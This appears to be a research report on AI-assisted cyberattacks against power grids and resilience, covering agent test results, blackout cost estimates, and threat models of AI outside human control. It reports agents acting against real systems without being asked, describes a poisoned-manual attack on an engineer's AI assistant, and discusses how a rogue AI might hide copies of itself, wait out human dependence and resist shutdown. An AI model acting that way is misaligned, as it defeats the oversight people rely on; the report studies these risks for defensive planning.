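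Irregular, an outside laboratory, tested part of that claim. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI ran different tests, so its findings and Irregular's can both be true. Irregular's results suggest that thorough protection still made a difference in September 2026.

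AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run real network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents in more realistic conditions and found that they could complete part of an attack but were far from reliable. Their results varied widely between runs, they struggled with long sequences of steps, and they left warning signs when the network had defences. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also described attacks by current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

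A noisy attack is easier to catch only if someone is monitoring the system and recognizes what they see. Staff at one of the Polish heating plants at first mistook the December 2025 attack for a contractor's error. A small water utility with no security staff might not notice a clumsy AI agent.

Agents have also acted against real systems without being asked to. OpenAI tightened its controls on testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's count of 19 such attempts in 122 test runs in July, none of which succeeded.

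### The lead that defenders have

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own computers, so they can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of these things after release, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Users can also remove its safeguards.

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, scored as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap had widened again.

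The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same abilities without supervision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability around March or April 2027. AISI warned in July that the past lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump closed models made in April.

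Defenders can't assume they will be safe in the meantime. The Monterrey attacker used closed models, whose developers could in principle have stopped the misuse. An attacker also doesn't need the best model to break into a badly defended network. *Sovereign by necessity* concludes that autonomous attacks on such networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. Uren (2026), a cybersecurity columnist, likewise argues that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to debate who should have access to Claude Mythos.

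Operators can change a factory password or disconnect a controller from the internet within six months, but replacing old controllers across a country, or passing and enforcing new rules, takes much longer. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, then withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

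For some flaws, defenders have no lead. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Power stations install fixes much more slowly than browsers, which usually update themselves. If models can do the same with fixes for industrial controllers, which Epoch AI did not test, the controllers' owners would be exposed for much longer.

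### Comparison with an adaptive automated attacker

The table sorts the evidence up to late 2026 by the five properties of an adaptive automated attacker. The first evidence column includes only attacks with documented AI use.

| Property | Seen in real attacks | Seen only in tests | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Finding a route towards industrial systems, and revising tools, within hours | Completing a whole attack on a simulated industrial system | Damaging hits in quick succession |
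| Number of simultaneous targets | Stealing data from many office systems at once | None | Disabling many physical sites at once |
| Learning from results | Correcting tools that had failed | Using each step to plan the next through a 32-step attack | Watching repairs and timing the next strike |
| Cost per attempt | No published figures | About $46 for one attempt on the simulated company network with GLM-5.2 | The cost of causing physical damage |
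| Susceptibility to deterrence | No evidence either way | None | An AI attacker that changed course because of a threat |

Preparation, the slowest part of earlier attacks on power grids, was faster at Monterrey. But the repair formula depends on the time between effective hits, and no AI-assisted attacker is known to have made even one on industrial equipment. The July attacks on American water systems reached many sites in a short time. If investigators show that AI drove them, they would be the first field evidence of AI-assisted disruption at many sites.

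The $46 is the cost of one attempt with GLM-5.2, whether or not it succeeds, and the model got only about a third of the way through the attack on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 per attempt but did worse. An attacker could afford thousands of attempts at these prices, but repeated attempts against a real network would give defenders more chances to notice.

People were behind all the known attacks, so threats or bargains might in principle have influenced the attackers. Iran varied its missile targets in the Gulf according to how governments behaved, and might choose its hackers' targets the same way. On 18 August the US Department of Justice charged 17 Iranians over a separate campaign of cyber theft, but there is no published evidence that the charges changed anyone's behaviour. Nobody could threaten the Monterrey attacker, because Dragos found no overlap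 between the attacker and any group it tracks.

### Small disruptions and fast-growing ability

Sceptics can point out that the incidents in summer 2026 did less recorded harm than a single large Russian missile attack on Ukraine's grid, even if AI contributed to all of them. Experts told Axios that AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, not fundamentally changing how they break in. If so, familiar precautions should still work.

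Finding a flaw is also only an early step towards causing a blackout. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it, and damaging a physical process takes further knowledge. The hackers who attacked the substation near Kyiv in 2016 failed at that last stage despite 31 months of preparation.

However, AI's abilities are changing faster than the record of incidents. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth in task length from almost threefold to almost sixfold. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them,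 so the test can no longer measure how far ahead of the trends they are.

Public reporting on incidents lags by months. The Mexican intrusions began in December, but Gambit Security did not publish its findings until April. The British shutdown became public about a month after it happened, and CERT Polska published its account of a hack from the previous December in August. Much of what the public knew in late 2026 therefore concerned attacks with models from the first half of the year or earlier. The absence of a major AI-assisted blackout is good evidence about those models but weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

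Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of industrial systems, goes further. He says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that the reconnaissance the American agencies describe is the first half of an operation to cause disruption, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That may be true of an attack on a water pump whose controller accepts commands from the internet, but it was not true of the attack on the Kyiv substation in 2016.

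The evidence gives good reason to expect more intrusions at poorly protected sites, including by attackers who know little about industrial equipment. There is much less reason to expect long outages, because the tests measure whether an agent can complete an attack, not how long engineers would need to undo the damage. AISI is developing simulations with active defences, which should show how much the agents' success depended on the lack of them.

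## Threat models: an AI-enabled grid attack and AI outside human control

No AI-assisted attack is known to have caused a blackout, so anyone estimating the risk has to reason from an imagined attack. Analysts do this with a threat model, which describes who attacks, what they can do and how much harm results. The harm depends heavily on how fast people can restore what they lose. In one threat model, attackers use AI to black out a large part of the United States. In another, AI systems escape human control, and governments must decide whether to switch off the networks and power stations that keep those systems running.

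### A $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. GovAI estimates that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, and that this would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

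Measured in person-hours without power, a week-long blackout affecting a hundred million people would be roughly four orders of magnitude larger than the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours. The Ukraine attack cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The ratio is about 12,000 if each customer counts as one person, and about 5,000 if each stands for two or three people. It would be higher if most customers got power back in less than six hours.

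The damage estimate is less certain. A cost of $100 billion spread over 700 million person-days is $143 per person per day. Two other estimates help to judge that figure. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a report by the insurance market and the University of Cambridge, describes a fictional cyberattack that leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. Knake gives the cost of the August 2003 blackout, when 50 million people lost power for up to four days.

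| Blackout | People | Average days without power | Loss | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's mildest version, direct loss of sales | 93 million | 3.8 | $61 billion | $173 |
| Lloyd's mildest version, all losses over five years | 93 million | 3.8 | $243 billion | $691 |
| August 2003 | 50 million | 4 at most | $4–10 billion | At least $20–50 |

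These figures are not adjusted to today's prices, so inflation explains part of the gap between 2003 and the rest. Lloyd's estimates look high. By its own data, the region produced about $146 of output per person per day, less than the direct loss alone. The loss can exceed output because sales figures count the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another. The five-year total is nearly five times normal output for each day without power, and it depends partly on Lloyd's assumption about how much confidence businesses and consumers would lose.

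GovAI's blackout would have to last three to seven weeks to cost $100 billion at the 2003 rate, but only a day and a half at Lloyd's five-year rate. A week is a reasonable estimate between the two, though the range matters because keeping a grid down for a month is much harder than keeping it down for a day or two.

Estimates of lost output would miss some of the harm, including deaths. Texas had about 24 excess deaths per million residents in the 2021 winter storm, when outages lasted up to four days. The same rate among 100 million people would mean about 2,400 deaths. The toll could be higher, since many Texans never lost power, or lower if the attack came in mild weather.

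### Two ways to keep the power off

GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause a blackout of this size. They could physically damage equipment the grid cannot run without, or set off a cascading failure and then stop operators from restoring power.

Physical damage takes a long time to repair, so attackers have less need to strike again. A cascading failure leaves most of the equipment intact, and operators can restart the grid within hours or days unless someone keeps interfering. Spain's grid took about 15 and a half hours to restart in 2025. Suppose that an American region recovered as fast and that its supply rose steadily. Attackers who brought the grid down each time it was fully restored would have to succeed ten more times in a week, and people would still have power about half the time. To keep the whole region without power, they would have to disrupt the restart almost continuously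 while operators tried to shut them out.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route, so there seems to be no one missing tool or skill that would make the attack possible if AI supplied it. Attackers appear to be limited most by their capacity to coordinate many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The hackers of 2015 needed 19 months to prepare attacks on three power companies. Knake mentions a scenario in which the loss of just nine transformers causes widespread outages. This doesn't contradict GovAI, because starting an outage takes less than sustaining one for a week.

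If GovAI is right, a test of whether a model can break into one industrial controller is a poor measure of the danger of a $100 billion attack. A better test would measure how many different sites a group of agents could prepare to attack at once, and how much human help they needed. AI might make its largest difference in the number of sites, since agents are easy to copy.

### What Lloyd's assumed about restoration

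In the Lloyd's scenario, hackers spend months inside the control rooms of power stations and then damage 50 generators on a summer day. The failure spreads across 15 states and Washington, DC. Half of the affected area has power again within three days, and 90% within two weeks. In the most severe version, the hackers damage 100 generators and it takes four weeks to reach 90%.

The damaged generators stay out of service for an average of three and a half to five and a half months, but power returns long before they are repaired because the region has spare capacity. Only 50 of its 676 large generators, about 7%, are damaged. The others can meet most of the demand, although the areas that use the most power have rolling blackouts for weeks. Much of the delay occurs because power companies won't reconnect undamaged generators until they know what wrecked the others. Faster investigation would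 therefore shorten the blackout, as would faster repair.

Lloyd's also assumed that the hackers would strike only once. In its scenario, they infect more than 70 generators and attack 50, but never use the remaining 20 or so to strike again during the restart. Ukraine's engineers have usually faced repeated attacks. If the hackers did strike again, restoring power would take longer than Lloyd's estimated.

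The estimates of how long the power stays off draw on American outages between 2002 and 2014, according to Lloyd's' *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015). Storms caused most of the largest outages, and storms don't interfere with repairs. Some of the data are plainly wrong. One entry records thunderstorms cutting off power to 148.8 million customers in part of a region with 93 million inhabitants. Lloyd's judged its scenario to be within the range of one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to withstand. If that judgement rests on these data, it deserves little weight.

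GovAI's one-week blackout is the length needed to reach $100 billion in costs, not a forecast of how long operators would take to restore power. If they restored it in two days, the same attack would cost about $29 billion at GovAI's daily rate. The likelihood of the $100 billion scenario therefore depends on the quality of restart plans and the supply of spare parts as well as on what AI can do.

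### Deterrence and the $10 billion threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed for it alone. AI that enabled less skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to cause one without AI. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how much the risk would grow if AI made the attack easier for them.

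Other threat models also assume that fear of retaliation limits the attack. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario restrict their targets partly to avoid "all out war" with the United States. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a highly capable attacker who wants to be able to black out about 1 million customers during an international crisis. The attacker hopes to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain.

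How well deterrence works depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker. In the Lloyd's scenario, investigators never identify the attacker. Knake expected the American government to be confident of the attacker's identity within weeks, and thought a traditional military response would be likely after damage on the scale Lloyd's describes. Past attacks give some support to both views. American prosecutors charged Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts, but not until 2020. An attacker might also count on being misidentified, or misjudge how much damage the attack would do. And once two countries are at war, the threat of retaliation deters much less, as Russia's open bombing of Ukraine's grid shows.

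GovAI thinks attacks costing $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards, because they appear qualitatively easier to carry out. If a day without power costs $143 per person, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for 17 hours. It also matches the upper estimate for the 2003 blackout, so an attacker could reach this level by starting a large cascade, without having to prevent recovery. Such an attack would still cause more than a thousand times the disruption of the 2015 outage.

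The attacker in GovAI's scenario seeks damage, and the $100 billion is lost whether or not anyone makes concessions. The relevant history is therefore how long repairs took, and what people suffered in the meantime, in places such as Iraq, Puerto Rico and Ukraine. Pape found that attacks on civilian life rarely win concessions. That might discourage a government from ordering the attack, but if the attack happened anyway, the blackout would last just as long. The finding applies more directly to the attacker who wants to threaten a million customers in a crisis, since that attacker may hope to change American policy.

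### AI outside human control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control of an AI is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its plan for responding to such incidents on this distinction. If people can still regain control, they can contain the AI, remove it and rebuild. No emergency plan will help if recovery is impossible, so people can only make that outcome less likely in advance.

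Some of these incidents would have no attacker. Many AI systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, or a society might become too dependent on AI to be willing to switch it off. For fast-moving accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt share trading when prices plunge. But a circuit breaker protects only against failures its designers foresaw, as the automatic power cuts in the Iberian blackout showed.

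Gruetzemacher uses the term "adversarial loss of control" for cases where an AI intentionally undermines human control. The AI's goal is control, or at least freedom from human interference, and it need not be seeking concessions or damage. It may even have reason to protect the power grid, since it needs electricity too.

Trying to shut down an AI outside human control would reverse the roles in most of the historical cases. The government would be the attacker, trying to remove the AI's capacity to operate, and the AI would benefit from slack, substitution and repair. Governments that bombed factories and power stations often underestimated how long the enemy could keep functioning. Officials trying to shut down an AI that had spread to many sites could make the same mistake.

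### Cutting off what the AI needs

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one area. The proposed response grows with the danger, starting with measures that affect no more than a single data centre. The next level includes shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks and disabling robots. The highest level is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

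A general blackout intended to stop an AI could harm households first, because many data centres have backup generators and most homes do not. Similarly, in Iraq in 1991, the government and army had backup power while the public water supply failed. Disconnecting only the data centres running the AI would do much less harm, but officials would need to know which ones to disconnect, and they might not if the AI had spread to consumer devices.

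Cutting networks has problems too. In a 2025 analysis that Gruetzemacher discusses, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered shutting down the internet, using specialised AI against the rogue system, and setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He found a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could still help, though the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. Iran's near-total internet shutdown in 2026 suggests that a determined government can cut off most of its own country, but it could not make every other government do the same.

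Even after containing the AI, officials would need to eliminate every copy before restoring power and networks, or they would face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI once restrictions ease. Replacing all network and computing equipment would make officials nearly certain that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely to happen. The shutdown could therefore last far longer than a normal blackout, or officials might have to repeat it.

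### The price of an emergency shutdown

At GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, cutting off power to all 340 million Americans would cost about $49 billion a day. The daily cost would probably rise as stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses hurricanes to estimate the cost of loss-of-control scenarios. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of important systems, and people take systems offline as they lose trust in AI. One of the paper's comparisons is a Hurricane Maria that strikes the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's yearly output. The comparison could overstate the cost, because Maria wrecked houses and power lines, which a deliberate shutdown would leave standing. It could also understate the cost, because Puerto Rico received aid from the mainland, and a country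 that had shut down everywhere at once would have no unaffected region to send help.

Restarting the grid would be hard even if no equipment were damaged. A government that had cut communications as well as power would need a separate system to coordinate the restart, and would have to be sure the AI could not use it.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for such a shutdown makes officials more willing to order one. Officials who expect mass hunger will hesitate until the AI is doing even greater harm, and by then it may be too well established to stop. If the country has food stores, secure supplies of medicine and backup power for essential services, officials can act sooner. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

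The argument is plausible, though no government has ever blacked out its whole country to stop a threat of this kind. The nearest precedent is rationing in Ukraine, where operators have cut off millions of customers on a schedule to save the grid, and most people have put up with it. But those cuts usually lasted hours, and the reason for them was obvious. People would be less likely to accept a national shutdown to stop an AI that few of them had noticed.

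Making a shutdown less disruptive could also lead to more false alarms. Gruetzemacher says that the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but accepts that officials may not reach that confidence quickly. The framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify a loss of control, so it is hard to tell how often officials would shut down the power unnecessarily.

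A switch that can quickly turn off the country's power would also make the grid harder to defend against human attackers, because it would be an attractive target for anyone planning the blackout in GovAI's scenario. Gruetzemacher proposes physical controls that nobody can operate or bypass through a computer network alone, and would require two people to approve a restart. These measures reduce the danger of hacking, but trained staff must be at every site when the order comes. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect AI systems if someone tampers with the breakers. That is a safe default only if the grid and other essential services can run without those AI systems.

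### Would the AI wait?

An AI capable of seizing control might realise that people could still cut off its electricity. It might behave well until robots could run the power stations and factories without human workers, and only then seize control. A shutdown plan that relies on the AI's dependence on people would be useless by that point.

A related argument appears in a dispute over human extinction. RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Vermeer argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. An AI that still relied on human technicians would also lose their support by killing them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not need to hurry once people had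 lost control, because they would probably never regain control. It could also make people do much of the killing, for example by forcing one part of the population to attack another.

This is a good reply to the claim that extinction would be too difficult, but it concerns an AI that has already won. An AI still waiting for its chance cannot count on unlimited time, because its developers might discover its plans, change its goals or replace it. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks instead of waiting. That would give people a chance to stop it while it still depended on them. The pressure to act early would be weaker if the AI expected its successors to share its goals, since it could leave the task to them.

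Gruetzemacher's other reply is to keep the AI dependent on people however long it waits. Robots could carry hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive coded permission from a site under human control. Large power stations could keep physical shutdown switches. These measures don't require people to outwit the AI, but they work only if manufacturers install them almost everywhere and the people in charge cannot be tricked or persuaded into helping it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges the danger of persuasion and the need for international cooperation.

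Gruetzemacher also hopes that a credible shutdown plan would deter an AI from trying to take over. Nobody knows whether it would, but a plan that keeps power and factories under human control would be useful even if it didn't deter the AI.

Waiting could also make people more dependent on AI, since staff may forget how to run equipment without it as companies hand it more work. Gruetzemacher includes this process under "slow capture". Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand in 2015 because they still had manual controls and knew how to use them. A power company that lost those skills would find it harder to disconnect its AI, even if the AI did nothing to resist.

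## Which resilience findings hold against adaptive automated attackers

Societies under attack have kept going for eight main reasons. Attackers misjudged which targets mattered most and paused long enough for repairs. Spare capacity and substitutes made up for losses, scattered sites were hard to hit, and engineers could run equipment by hand. Help came from places that were not under attack, people cooperated and refused to give in, and attackers held back because of cost, fear or politics. Most of these reasons depend on limits on what attackers can or will do, and AI agents may remove some of those limits.

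In a physical attack, AI can choose targets and guide weapons, but people still have to build and supply the weapons. In a digital attack, AI agents can do most of the work themselves. An AI outside human control would probably have to start with digital attacks, since it would need people or robots to carry out physical ones.

### Finding the critical targets

Allied planners in the Second World War bombed ball-bearing factories and spared Germany's overstretched power stations. They knew much less about the German economy than the officials who ran it, so the finding that attackers misjudge which targets are critical depends on attackers lacking data or the means to analyse it.

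The analysis has been cheap for more than twenty years. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, built an attacker–defender model, which treats an attack on a grid as a game with two moves. The attacker first disables the lines, transformers and substations whose loss does the most harm, within a fixed budget. The grid operator then sends power through the remaining equipment so as to keep the cost as low as possible. The attacker therefore looks for

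max over x of [ min over y of cost(x, y) ],

where x is the set of targets and y is the operator's response. The cost is that of generating electricity plus a large penalty for unmet demand.

They tested the model on a standard test grid with a demand of 2,850 MW. There were six attackers, and it took one to destroy a line, two to destroy a transformer and three to destroy a substation. One plan destroyed six lines and immediately cut off 1,373 MW, or 48% of demand. But crews could rebuild a line in three days, so the total loss would be at most about 99,000 megawatt-hours. When repair times were included, the model's plan was to destroy a large substation, a transformer in another substation and one line. Replacing a substation or transformer took 32 days, so the loss was 557,712 megawatt-hours, more than five times as much. The hardest calculations took about 200 seconds on a personal computer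 of the time.

An attacker therefore needs data more than computing power. The test grid is public, but the layout of a real grid, the load on each line and the location of spares are harder to find. Hackers inside a grid company's network can copy this information, and AI agents can read stolen files much faster than people can. An attacker with only missiles must rely on spies, satellite images and public information. Some public information is hard to withhold because people need it. Ukraine's local grid companies publish outage schedules so that people can plan their day, and Russia can use them to see roughly where power is short.

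A grid company can run the same calculation with better data. When Salmeron and colleagues made the two substations in the worst attack invulnerable, the worst remaining attack they found caused a loss of 272,160 megawatt-hours, about half as much as the original. Their model leaves out cascading failures, cyberattacks and repeat strikes, so the most important sites on a real grid may differ from those it identifies. It also assumes that the attacker strikes before the operator can adapt. If the operator has already protected the two best targets, the attacker can do less damage, however clever the attacker is.

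### When attacks outpace repair crews

German ball bearing production recovered during a four-month pause in American bombing, which happened because the Americans were losing too many bombers. Better planning software would not have replaced those bombers. The supply of weapons still determines the pace of a physical attack, and Russia raised its pace mainly by building drones. In a digital attack, an attempt may cost only a few dollars, so the attacker has little reason to pause between attempts. Successful attacks may be harder to repeat, since operators can disconnect the equipment after the first one. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents can damage the same site again and again.

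If the pauses do disappear, repair crews can fall behind permanently. Suppose an attacker makes h hits a day, and each takes w crew-days to repair, where a crew-day is one crew working for one day. If the country has N crews, the backlog of unfinished work changes each day by

h × w − N crew-days.

While h × w is less than N, the crews catch up. Once it exceeds N, the backlog grows every day, and each newly damaged site waits longer than the last, even though no single repair has become harder.

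Ukraine's energy ministry counted about 13 strikes a day in autumn 2026. If each took five crew-days to repair, which is only an assumption, the country would need 65 crews to keep up. The war's first four years averaged about four attacks a day (OSW, 2026), which would have required 20 crews. In early November the ministry reported 128 attacks in one week (Мирний, 2026), or about 18 a day, which would require 91 crews. A country with only 65 would fall behind by about five sites a day. After a week, every crew would need almost three days to clear the backlog.

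The result depends heavily on the assumed five crew-days. Repairs around Kyiv took four days in November, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). At 13 hits a day, four-day repairs would require 52 crews with one crew at each site, or 104 with two. Crews also have to stop during air raids. If alerts took up a quarter of their working time, Ukraine would need 87 crews instead of 65. A drone attack on a service vehicle in the Sumy region wounded three engineers that same week, so the number of crews can fall while hits are rising.

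More than 50,000 people helped with repairs in Ukraine the previous winter, so the country almost certainly has more than 65 crews of some kind. It is more likely to run short of high-voltage transformers or people who can install them. Suppose that one hit in ten destroys a large transformer, and that the country starts with 100 spares and receives ten more each month. At 13 hits a day, the spares would last a little over three months.

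Digital attacks could overwhelm a different group of workers, the specialists who clean compromised networks. If agents disabled 100 utilities in one night, and a specialist needed 20 days to clean each network, 50 specialists would need 40 days. The attackers could strike the first utilities again before anyone reached the last ones. But software can speed up digital repairs far more than it can speed up the repair of a turbine. A utility that can reload its controllers from clean backups within an hour hardly needs the specialists to restore power, although it still needs them to find out how the attackers got in.

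### Spares and substitutes

Slack, such as diesel in a tank or treated water in a reservoir, absorbs a loss equally well whether an AI or an air force caused it. Substitution depends more on the attacker, because some attackers can disable the substitute too. When hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile network in 2023, many customers switched to its rivals. They could not have done so if AI agents had disabled all the networks on the same day.

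Russia took years to learn to attack cities' power stations and their links to the national grid at the same time. Agents that can search a whole economy for alternatives might plan such a combined attack from the start, but they would still need enough weapons to carry out a physical one.

For power grids, the most useful slack may be a small stock of spare transformers. *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid* (Salmeron and Wood, 2015) adds quick-to-install spares to the attacker–defender model and tests it on realistic data for an American regional grid with more than 500 substations, of which the attacker could destroy five. A few spares greatly reduced the loss, but more than about four brought no further benefit, even though the attack could disable many more transformers. On a smaller test grid, the benefit stopped at three or four spares. In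 one case the attacker then switched from substations to single junctions, where spare transformers were no use.

In this model, the attacker strikes only once and crews can replace everything within 30 days. But new transformers take years to arrive, so spares should be more valuable than they appear in the model. An attacker who returns would also use up the spares, so four may be plenty for a single attack but far too few for a winter of repeated attacks like Ukraine's.

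### Many small units with the same software

Dispersal protects a country when each weapon can hit only one site and the attacker has few weapons. Cheap drones have weakened this protection. Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026) analyses 270 strikes on Ukraine's energy system that a London research group confirmed from video. Small substations accounted for 31% of the strikes in the winter of 2024–25 and 58% of those in the following winter. The sample leaves out strikes that nobody filmed, so it could be unrepresentative, but the change is consistent with the growth in drone production. Russia launched more than 27,000 long-range drones between November 2025 and March 2026, about nine for each of Ukraine's 3,000 or so smaller transformers.

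Ukraine can't put air defences around all 3,000 small substations, but dispersal still limits the harm from each hit, because each one serves at most tens of thousands of people. Russia had to use many drones to cause as much harm as a few missiles could by hitting a large power station.

Having many sites may give no protection against a digital attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 small generators, each with a 1% chance of being disabled by an attack this year. If the failures are independent, the country should expect to lose about ten, and the chance of losing more than 30 is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same software, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that disables them all. The expected loss is still ten, so a planner who looks only at the average would miss the 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

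Solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, are an example. Many manufacturers monitor and update theirs over the internet. Spain lost about 2,500 MW of generation in 80 seconds before its blackout in 2025. An attacker would have to switch off 500,000 home systems of 5 kW each to remove as much. An air force couldn't bomb that many roofs, but someone who took over a large manufacturer's update service might reach that many inverters in a day. In Poland in December 2025, hackers reached more than 30 wind and solar farms but didn't stop them generating.

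An attacker could do more harm with large batteries than with solar panels, since batteries can draw power from the grid as well as supply it. Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) describes computer simulations by Centrii, a company that assesses the security of energy sites. The attacker would only need to make the batteries charge or discharge together, or respond late to grid signals, without damaging any of them.

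| | Britain | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batteries needed for a blackout | 29% | 5.4% |
| Number of units | About 400 | About 1,500 |
| People affected | 67 million | 30 million |
| Economic damage | £2–10 billion | $12–65 billion |

Centrii puts the chance of a major attack on batteries within five years at 92%. No such attack has caused a blackout, so this figure depends almost entirely on the company's assumptions. Centrii also has a financial interest in battery owners being worried. Its unit counts imply about 1,400 units in Britain and 28,000 in Texas, so a "unit" probably means something different in each place. The mechanism Centrii describes is more believable than its probability estimate, because its simulated collapse takes less than two minutes and Spain's real one took about 90 seconds.

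The case for better protection doesn't depend on the 92% figure. Centrii estimates that bringing the Texan batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $0.8–2.8 billion. Even at the highest cost and with the least blackout damage, the work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that blackout by 23 percentage points. In the most favourable case, a cut of just over one point would be enough.

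Owners can keep the benefits of dispersal by making the units less alike. If five manufacturers had equal shares of the market and used different software, a flaw in one product would affect a fifth of the units. Manufacturers can also send each update to a few sites before the rest, and build in limits that no remote command can override. These measures work equally well against human and AI attackers.

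### Manual operation and outside help

Manual operation is the best-tested defence against digital attack. Once staff have disconnected the computers, the sophistication of the attacker's software no longer matters, so manual operation would also work against an AI outside human control. It is of little use against missiles, because it requires the equipment to be intact.

The number of sites also limits manual operation. Half a million home inverters are too many to run by hand. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 3,000 substations would need about 12,600 people. Utilities could send far fewer if the switches needed attention only once or twice a day, but rationing requires frequent switching.

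Staff also need to know what to do. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid company whose engineers use an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with the manuals or notices that the assistant consults, so the assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching operation. A tired engineer carries it out during an emergency. A printed manual and a second opinion from a colleague might help here, but disconnecting the control system would not, because the harm comes through the engineer.

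Outside help, such as Ukraine's electricity imports, has also been important. It depends on the attacker being unable or unwilling to strike the helpers. Distance and borders limit digital attacks much less than physical ones, as NotPetya's spread to 65 countries showed. If grids in many countries failed in the same week, each country would keep its repair crews at home, and all would order transformers from the same few factories.

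Even within one country, someone has to direct the help. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates the response to a national cyber emergency but lacks clear authority to direct other parts of government. Private companies own most American infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate. An attack on several sectors could also disrupt the phones and networks that officials use to coordinate, so the commentary recommends a physical operations centre where they can meet. The proposal seems sensible and would also help after natural disasters such as hurricanes.

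A government directing an AI attack may spare third countries to avoid a wider war, as Russia has done with its missiles, but an AI outside human control might not have that reason to spare them.

### Cooperation and restraint

People in bombed cities and disaster areas have usually helped each other regardless of who or what caused the damage, but this cooperation depends on being able to communicate. An attacker with AI could send false evacuation orders or imitate a mayor's voice, which might slow people down or send them to the wrong place. There is little evidence on how long cooperation would last under such conditions.

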